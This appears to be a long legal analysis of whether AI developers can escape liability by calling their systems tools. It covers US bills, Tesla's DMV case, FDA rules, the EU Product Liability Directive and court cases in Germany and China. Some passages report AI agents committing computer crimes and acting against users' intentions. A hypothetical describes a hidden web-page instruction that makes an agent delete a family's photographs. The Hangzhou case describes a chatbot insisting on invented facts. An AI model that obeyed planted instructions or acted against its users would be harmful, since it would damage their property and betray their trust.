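| Hacking bill, autumn 2026 | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat | Civil and criminal liability for developers and operators of AI agents |
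| CLAIM Act, draft, October 2026 | Trahan | Easier suits by third parties against developers |

The RISE Act would write the advice-only form of the tool defense into law. If a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used an AI product for a client and the product made an error, the client could not sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless or had not published documentation about the model. The professional would remain responsible for using the product carefully. For example, if an AI system missed a tumor on a scan and a radiologist reasonably relied on its report, the patient would have no claim against the radiologist or the developer, even if the developer had tested the system carelessly.

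Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act two weeks after Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee about their sons' deaths. The act would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI products, and would bar developers from using their terms of service to waive that right. It would therefore fill the gap that the White House clause might leave, at least where the plaintiff can prove a defect.

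Obernolte and Trahan's draft was much longer and concentrated on preventing disasters. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page draft in which government-licensed auditors would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still regulate deployment. An ordinary wrongful-death claim would probably survive because it is not aimed at AI development, but developers could argue that a claim about how a company trained its model was an attempt to regulate training.

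Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety groups disliked the draft's preemption, House Democrats signaled strong opposition to the draft, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical of it.

The Senate draft in September was tougher on developers in one respect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it combined a duty of care with government power to stop the release of unsafe models. In June, OpenAI had supported compulsory government testing of the most capable models, but without giving the government power to "approve or block deployments." If only a regulator could enforce the federal duty of care, and the law also displaced state claims, injured people might be worse off than they are now.

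*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that under Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents, both the developer and the operator of an agent could face civil and criminal liability. This approach treats regulating the technology and regulating its use as compatible.

A week later Trahan, who had helped write the June draft, released the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) explains in Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The White House clause would prevent largely the same people from suing. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

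None of the six has become law, and any that have not passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats could enact the CLAIM Act only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Transformer cites a *New York Times* analysis from May, which found that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047, was the largest donor in the 2026 midterms, with $115.5 million. OpenAI has distanced itself from Leading the Future, a political group that opposes much AI regulation, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has donated to the group.

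### The gun makers' statute

The White House clause closely resembles the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, the 2005 statute that shields gun makers and dealers. Starting in 1998, dozens of cities and counties sued gun companies over the cost of shootings. The companies usually won, but they told Congress that the legal bills could ruin them. The statute also ended suits already in court.

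The statute allows negligent entrustment claims like the one against K-Mart. It also allows suits against a company that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing part of this second exception to sue Remington, and settled for $73 million in 2022. The Supreme Court read another part of the same exception narrowly in Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson.

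The exception for defective designs does not cover injuries from a gun fired in a deliberate criminal act, because the statute treats that act as the only legal cause of the injury. A victim therefore cannot argue that a safer design would have stopped the criminal.

Under a similar statute for AI, the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting would lose her design claim, no matter how poor ChatGPT's safeguards were. She would still have a claim for negligent entrustment, which depends on what OpenAI knew about the gunman. The woman in *Doe v. OpenAI* would have a stronger entrustment claim, because she says OpenAI's staff reviewed her stalker's account and restored it.

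The case for immunity is weaker for OpenAI than for a gun maker, because OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT while people use it. A developer that publishes an open model, which anyone can download and run, is more like a gun maker, because both lose control of the product once other people have it.

SB 3444 proposed limiting liability without creating a fund for victims, while other immunity statutes leave victims with a source of compensation. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of nuclear plant operators but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together would provide about $16 billion after an accident. A federal program created in 1986 limits suits against vaccine makers and pays injured people from a tax on each dose.

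### Are limits justified?

The best argument for limits is that developers capture only part of the value they create, so full liability can deter them from releasing models that would do more good than harm. Suppose a small team could publish an open model that would save its users $10 million in total and earn the team $200,000. If the team expected to pay $1 million in damages for misuse, it would keep the model private, and the public would lose far more than the misuse would have cost. A large company could spread the same risk across its paying customers.

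Open models make this worse because their publishers cannot see what users do, close accounts or fix copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with enough skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If courts treated every such change as foreseeable misuse, careful publishers might stop releasing models, and their users would depend on a few large companies.

Unlimited liability is also a problem because one model can serve hundreds of millions of people, so a single error can injure many at once. Insurers may be unwilling to cover losses they cannot estimate. Juries that see one terrible death may also judge a safeguard more harshly than they would if they saw all the harmless conversations it affected.

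These are good arguments against strict liability for everything a model's users do. They are weaker as arguments for immunity from negligence claims, because a developer that took reasonable care would already win a negligence case, though it might have to pay for a trial first. For example, the publisher of an open model could show that it tested for dangerous abilities before release and that it could do little afterwards.

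The main argument against limits is deterrence. A developer will spend more on testing a model, adding safeguards and delaying a release if it has to pay for the harm it could have prevented. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators behind the hacking bill argue liability would give companies more incentive to stop misuse. Regulators could order the same precautions, but they often know less than the developer about what its model can do.

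Liability already deters the largest harms least, because a developer can lose only what it has. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. SB 3444 would have removed this remaining deterrent in the cases where the public has most reason to want extra care.

Liability also matters as a source of compensation when it fails to deter harm. A poisoner or mass shooter can rarely pay for the injuries, so if the developer is immune, the victims or taxpayers pay. A legislature may decide that the benefits of AI justify this, but it should then openly fund compensation, as Congress did for vaccine injuries.

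A liability cap combined with compulsory insurance would address the concern about unlimited exposure at much lower cost to victims. Lawmakers could also let a developer use a good outside audit as evidence of reasonable care, if the auditor had assessed the safeguards themselves. Illinois's new audits would not be enough, because they mainly check whether a company followed its own plan. Publishers of open models have a reasonable claim to more protection after release, but a company that hosts its own chatbot should not get the same treatment, because it can still act on what it learns.

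## What do companies tell regulators and customers about the same systems?

Companies that ask lawmakers to limit their liability describe AI as something other people use, but they often tell customers that the same systems can work with little or no help. Tesla told California's regulator that its cars were not autonomous while it advertised trips that required no action from the driver, and in December 2025 the regulator found the advertising misleading. Contradictory descriptions rarely decide a lawsuit by themselves, but plaintiffs can use them as evidence. A company that deceives its customers may also be breaking the law even if no one is hurt.

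### Tesla's letters to California

SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 5, it could drive anywhere without a human. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counts only Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous in its regulations. A company needs a permit to run an autonomous car on public roads, but not to run a car that has only driver assistance.

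In late 2020 the DMV asked Tesla what City Streets could do, a feature Tesla was testing as part of the package it sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, replied in December that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", according to Carscoops. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* also quotes him as saying that City Streets would remain "an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature" after its full release. He said Tesla would seek permits for any truly autonomous features it developed later.

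The California DMV (2021) also released its notes of a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been predicting Level 5 by the end of the year. Asked about this, Tesla engineer CJ Moore said Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality". Moore said a car would need to go one or two million miles between driver interventions to reach higher levels. The cars in the trial had driven about 153,000 miles in total, so even a record with no interventions could not have shown that they were ready.

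In April the DMV wrote to Tesla that public misunderstanding of the technology's limits "can have tragic consequences".

### The advertising case

The DMV's case against Tesla covers advertising from May 2021, a month after that letter. Tesla said on its website that the system was designed to make journeys "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV accused Tesla of false advertising and sought action against its licenses to make and sell cars.

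In December 2023 Tesla argued that the California DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for years and had implicitly approved them, and that the DMV's false-advertising case violated the company's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023)). By June 2024 its lawyers were also arguing that Tesla told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

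The argument about future updates is consistent with Williams's letter, which did not rule out autonomous features later. It is less consistent with the sentence on the website, because a buyer would naturally read "no action required" as a description of the car on sale.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes the judge calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". It also reports that roughly a third of buyers in Tesla's own poll were at least partly confused about what the systems could do.

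The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted the judge's findings on 16 December but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before any suspension of its dealer license. Tesla had already begun calling its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licenses.

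Tesla is still contesting the finding. In a court filing dated 13 February 2026, it said every buyer and driver had seen "clear and repeated statements" that the features did not make the car autonomous. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla also criticized the DMV for calling no consumers as witnesses. The criticism is fair, but Tesla's own poll provides some of the missing consumer evidence.

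Customers suing as a group have had less success than the state. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California buyers bring class actions over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The judges said the buyers could not show that they had all been exposed to the claim (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

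### OpenAI's tools and agents

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the best-known description of AI as a tool when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes him calling GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature" and "a tool that people have a great deal of control over". His written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), describes ChatGPT as one of several "AI tools". Fox News reports that Altman told journalists the same day that the phrase mattered because it is "so tempting to anthropomorphize" AI.

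Altman was answering a question about jobs rather than liability. He came closer to the tool defense when he said users understood they "need to be responsible for verifying what the models say". But he then worried that as models improved, users would apply less of "their own discriminating thought process". A plaintiff could quote this as evidence that OpenAI foresaw people trusting ChatGPT too much. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI built safety into its systems "at all levels", an assurance that gives users a reason to check less.

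IBM's witness at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, also said that "AI is just a tool" and on that basis asked Congress to regulate particular uses instead of the technology.

OpenAI describes its products differently when it writes about their future. Its 2018 charter defines its goal, artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told customers that the program could handle complex tasks from start to finish on its own computer. In October 2026, it began rolling out Dots in ChatGPT, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as a system of autonomous agents.

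The descriptions differ partly because the systems changed. GPT-4 in 2023 mostly answered questions, while an agent can book a flight, so Altman's testimony was not false just because OpenAI later built more independent systems. But a developer that relies on the 2023 description in a case about an agent would be describing the wrong product.

Google was more explicit about responsibility in its March 2025 comments for the White House's AI Action Plan. It said that a model's developer often has little visibility into, or control over, how customers use the model, and that deployers are often better placed to manage the risks. That is reasonable for a model that Google licenses to a hospital, but it does not help Google in *Gavalas*, the suit over a man's suicide, because Google runs the Gemini chatbot itself.

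In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Answers to such orders are normally confidential, so the public cannot compare them with the companies' advertising.

### The eight state suits

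On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and share lawyers. Their main allegation, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI claimed without foundation that its products were safe. They say it misled the public through:

- statements to parents about safety;
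- claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable";
- age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for the app;
- its nonprofit status, which the states say it has largely abandoned;
- a pledge, which they say it did not keep, to devote more computing power to safety research.

The states contrast these statements with ChatGPT's alleged behavior, which includes encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. They also say that some agents have committed computer crimes or acted against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's recent admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. It is hard to blame users in this part of the suits, since they allegedly did not want what the agents did.

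The states are asking for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida's suit in June had already accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe", as the Florida Attorney General's announcement put it.

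OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The reply addresses OpenAI's current protections, but the states will also ask what the company knew when it made the earlier claims.

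The allegations vary in strength. A court may dismiss "trustworthy" as puffery, the legal term for ordinary sales talk. An age rating is a more specific claim, that the app is suitable for a 13-year-old. A broken pledge about research spending is usually deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it. Few parents would have chosen ChatGPT because of such a pledge.

### Medical software and the doctor's review

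In medicine, Congress has written a version of the tool defense into regulatory law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. A program must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
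- it displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual. The agency replaced that version on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the nonbinding guidance in full.

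Whether the FDA oversees a program as a device can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the doctor can review the basis for the prediction. But it will oversee the same program as a device if the prediction is for the next 24 hours. A doctor facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning, and the FDA notes that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions.

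The audience matters too. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers does not qualify for this exemption, however clearly it explains itself.

This test is more precise than the word "tool", because it requires a developer to give the doctor the means to disagree. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it, the results of validation studies and any information missing for the particular patient. But the test concerns only what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do. A program could qualify even if most doctors accepted its advice in seconds, which is the kind of review that UnitedHealth's patients complain about.

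Because the exemption depends on intended use, a company's advertising can undermine it. Under FDA rules, advertisements and salespeople's statements can be evidence of what a product is for. If a developer promises independent review in its documents but its salespeople tell hospitals that doctors can stop reading patients' records, the FDA can treat the use the salespeople describe as the intended one.

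A developer whose product is exempt from FDA regulation can still face a negligence suit, and it gives up a possible defense. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market through easier routes, so few developers would have had that defense anyway.

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI and published a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026). The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer would do. It also asked the FDA to keep exempt software out of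 the new rules.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, since developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their case is strong when a doctor cannot see why a model gave an answer, but weaker when the model gave its reasons and the doctor ignored an obvious mistake.

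### When inconsistency matters in law

Four narrow rules give legal weight to contradictions in how a company describes its product to different audiences, although no general rule requires those descriptions to match.

| Rule | What the other side must show | Which statements count |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the speaker | The company said it, or an employee said it about his or her work | Letters, testimony, advertisements and filings |
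| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe than ordinary users would expect | Mainly statements that users could see |
| Deceptive practices | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important | Advertisements and public claims about safety |
| Judicial estoppel | The company won earlier by taking a clearly inconsistent position | Positions in court, and sometimes in agency hearings |

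Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true, but a party's own statements are admissible against it. So a plaintiff can show a jury Altman's testimony or Williams's letter. The First Amendment generally prevents a court from punishing a company for lobbying, but a judge may still admit what its lobbyists said as evidence of what the company knew. The company can explain the statement or argue that it was about something else.

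Securities filings can help plaintiffs in the same way. Tesla has warned investors in its annual reports to expect claims over misuse of its driver-assistance technology, which makes it hard for the company to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports that flaws in its AI could lead to liability. These warnings are weak admissions, though, because companies list risks broadly to protect themselves against shareholder suits.

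When a court judges a design by what ordinary users expect, advertising matters because it shapes those expectations. This is partly why the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, the case over the fatal Autopilot crash, relied on Tesla's marketing. Williams's letter would do little to correct those expectations, since hardly any driver had read it. The letter is more useful as proof that Tesla knew Autopilot's limits.

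The law on deceptive practices has the widest reach, because a state usually does not have to show that any customer believed the claim. Under FTC policy, a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a poll showing that a third of them were confused would be damaging to a company. The attorneys general suing OpenAI should therefore avoid much of the difficulty of proving that customers saw the claims, which broke up the Tesla class.

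Judicial estoppel rarely applies, though it sounds like the most natural remedy. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court said judges should consider whether a party's new position clearly contradicts its old one, whether the party had persuaded a court to accept the old one, and whether the change would give it an unfair advantage. Advertisements are not positions taken in court, Altman's testimony did not win a case, and Williams's letter was correspondence rather than argument in a hearing.

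The rule could apply to Perplexity, which persuaded an appeals court that users, not the company, were entering Amazon's website. If Perplexity later told another court that it had entered the site itself, for example to claim rights in data from the site, Amazon could ask the judge to hold Perplexity to its earlier position. But Amazon could not use the rule to stop Perplexity from advertising how independently its agent shops.

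### Capable systems under a user's direction

The companies' best reply is that a highly capable system can still be under its user's direction. Pilots remain in charge of an airliner even when its autopilot flies for hours. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions and that they could interrupt it at any time. The phrase "join the workforce" is also consistent with this reply, since employees take instructions. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, saw no contradiction between Tesla's letters and its plans, because the company was promising self-driving in a later update.

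The comparison with pilots also shows that the reply leaves out training. Pilots train for years to supervise an autopilot, while a car buyer may get a few screens of warnings and a chatbot user a line of small print. A company that wants to rely on its users' supervision has to give them a realistic chance to supervise.

A court should therefore compare the advertising with the specific task the company says the user neglected, such as watching the road, checking an answer or approving a purchase. Praise for a system's abilities does not contradict an instruction to supervise it, but a company that told customers they could skip a task has little basis for blaming them when they do. The phrase "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" comes very close to such a statement.

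## How do courts and laws outside the United States treat the argument?

From 9 December 2026, the European Union will rule out much of the tool defense for new products that injure people or damage their private property. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats AI software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Blaming a third party will not reduce the damages. In January 2026, a Chinese court instead required a chatbot's user to prove that the developer was at fault. The United Kingdom still relies mainly on negligence.

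### Which products the EU directive covers

An EU directive sets out what member states' national laws must achieve. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive.

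Whether the old or new rules apply depends on when the product went on sale, not when the injury happened. If software that has been on sale unchanged since 2025 injures someone in 2027, the old rules apply, and they left it unclear whether software was a product at all. But chatbots rarely stay unchanged, and under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a substantial modification through an update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as putting the product on the market again. Unless safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial if the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee it and it alters or increases the danger. Developers may therefore argue that routine updates leave an older chatbot under the old rules.

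Many governments are late in putting the EU Product Liability Directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

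The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. A family in Spain would have to rely on existing Spanish law or sue the Spanish state for its delay. Judges must interpret Spanish law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

### Blaming users, outsiders and the system

Article 4 counts software as a product, and according to the preamble this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A developer in Europe therefore cannot avoid strict liability by calling its chatbot a service, though it might be able to in the United States.

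The victim must still show a defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product. Under the preamble, this includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behavior of children. The preamble also rules out using warnings to make an otherwise defective product safe. On facts like those in *Raine*, OpenAI's referrals to crisis services would not excuse a chatbot that was unsafe for teenagers.

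A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes that defense for software within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a learning system able to "develop unexpected behaviour" also remains liable for the harm. These rules go further than California's AB 316, which bars only the autonomy defense.

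One defense based on unpredictability remains. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. A developer might argue this about a newly discovered way of manipulating language models, but not about invented answers, which the whole industry knows about. Member states are allowed to exclude this defense. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

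Article 13 is the provision that most weakens the misuse form of the tool defense. When a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the manufacturer is still liable for all of it. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction on a web page, and a family's AI agent reads it and deletes their photographs, which cost €3,000 to recover. If a reasonably safe agent would have ignored the instruction, the developer owes the full €3,000, however blameworthy the criminal is. A court could reduce the sum only if the family had been careless too, for instance by not installing an update that would have prevented the loss.

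The outcome would be less certain if the user were the criminal, as in the Florida State University shooting. The preamble's explanation of when a court may presume a defect describes foreseeable use as including "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer could argue that planning a murder is neither. The victims could reply that Article 13 contains no exception for crimes, and that the preamble's example of a third party is someone who exploits a security flaw.

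Developers can still argue, in limited cases, that the deployer is responsible. A business counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on a chatbot, or if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then markets it. If a company puts another developer's defective model in its product, the developer is liable alongside that company unless the developer proves that the defect came from the company's design or instructions.

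Neither contract terms nor national law can limit liability under the directive. A member state could not cap damages for injuries the directive covers, or pass an immunity for them like the one in Illinois's SB 3444.

### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Such disclosure is routine in US lawsuits, but many European courts have allowed much less. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

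Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect if:

- the developer fails to hand over the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Another presumption, which could matter more for AI, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of this complexity and says claimants should not have to explain them. It also mentions the link between a medicine and an illness, so a family might use the presumption to show that a chatbot had made a user's mental illness worse. The developer can rebut any of these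 presumptions but must produce the evidence to do so.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property that is not used solely for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. The restaurants whose orders an agent cancelled, the supplier whose drawings an agent deleted, and job applicants like Derek Mobley would have to rely on another law, often one that requires fault.

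European law has also addressed the question raised by the mushroom encyclopedia, whether information can be a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of a few minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise treats software as a product but not information, such as the content of an e-book.

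If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would cite that ruling and argue that the answer was information. The reader could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, while the chatbot's software produced the mistake. The reader has the better argument, because the preamble refers to software causing damage "through its execution", and a chatbot generates its answers by executing software. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

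### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims that do depend on fault. Victims would still have had to prove carelessness, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Industry associations had pressed for withdrawal, arguing that the new Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act made more rules unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, blamed industry lobbyists. The February announcement came as US Vice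 President JD Vance was attacking European AI rules at a summit in Paris, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied giving in to American pressure.

The withdrawal mainly hurts people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes. For example, a shopkeeper who loses a loan because a bank carelessly used a faulty scoring program must prove fault and causation under national law, with whatever access to evidence that law allows.

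### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A Munich court has considered whether the user or the operator is responsible for what a chatbot writes. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. When GEMA's staff asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, it reproduced them exactly or with small changes. OpenAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the output.

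The court rejected that argument on 11 November 2025, holding that the operator is liable because it controls the process, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models and determined their architecture. According to the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2025), control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt.

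GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the song "Atemlos". A user who typed in half the lyrics and pressed ChatGPT to complete them might be a harder case. The exception resembles the jailbreak defense in US tort law, and it gives developers a reason to keep records of how users obtained an output.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how much it had earned from them and pay damages. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The case was pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and no appeal ruling was publicly known by early December.

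The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion about trademarks a week before the Munich ruling. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Stability AI blamed users for generating pictures with Getty's watermarks. The judge held the developer responsible because it controlled the model's training data, though Getty lost most of its case on other grounds.

### False statements in Germany

German courts have also been unreceptive to the argument when software produces false statements about people or organizations. In 2024 a court in Kiel ruled against the operator of a business information website whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that no human had been involved, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to publish the software's results.

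In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a temporary order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own because it appeared on Grok's account. The order carries less weight than *GEMA* because the court issued it without a full hearing. The contested ruling against Google over its AI Overviews is similar.

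These cases were easier to win than a suit for compensation would have been. Under German law, a person can usually get a court order to stop a false statement without showing that anyone was careless. Damages normally require fault, so a developer that removes a falsehood promptly may owe nothing for the harm the falsehood has already done.

### The Hangzhou chatbot's promise

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he produced official admissions documents, according to City News Service. Liang sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan.

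The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent", so the chatbot could not promise anything on its own behalf. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the developer had not authorized it to make promises for the company either. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG.

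Some US bills deny AI systems personhood to protect victims, but in the Hangzhou case the same premise helped the company, because it meant that the chatbot's statements bound nobody. The result is still reasonable, since no sensible user would think that a general chatbot could commit its developer to pay 100,000 yuan. A shop's AI sales agent with the power to agree on prices would be different, because the shop would have authorized it to make offers.

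Liang also argued that the false information had misled him. The court treated the chatbot's answers as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered harm. It feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. It also found that the developer had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. Gowling WLG describes the Chinese courts' approach as strict on illegal content but "pragmatic on accuracy".

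Li (2026), writing in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls the decision a landmark, but it does not bind other Chinese courts. Liang, unlike Jake Moffatt in the Air Canada case, could not show any loss. A Chinese court might be less lenient with a developer if a false answer had put someone in hospital.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general statute on liability for AI. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it covers "goods" and electricity, and lawyers generally doubt that it extends to software sold on its own. A person injured by a chatbot would therefore probably have to prove negligence.

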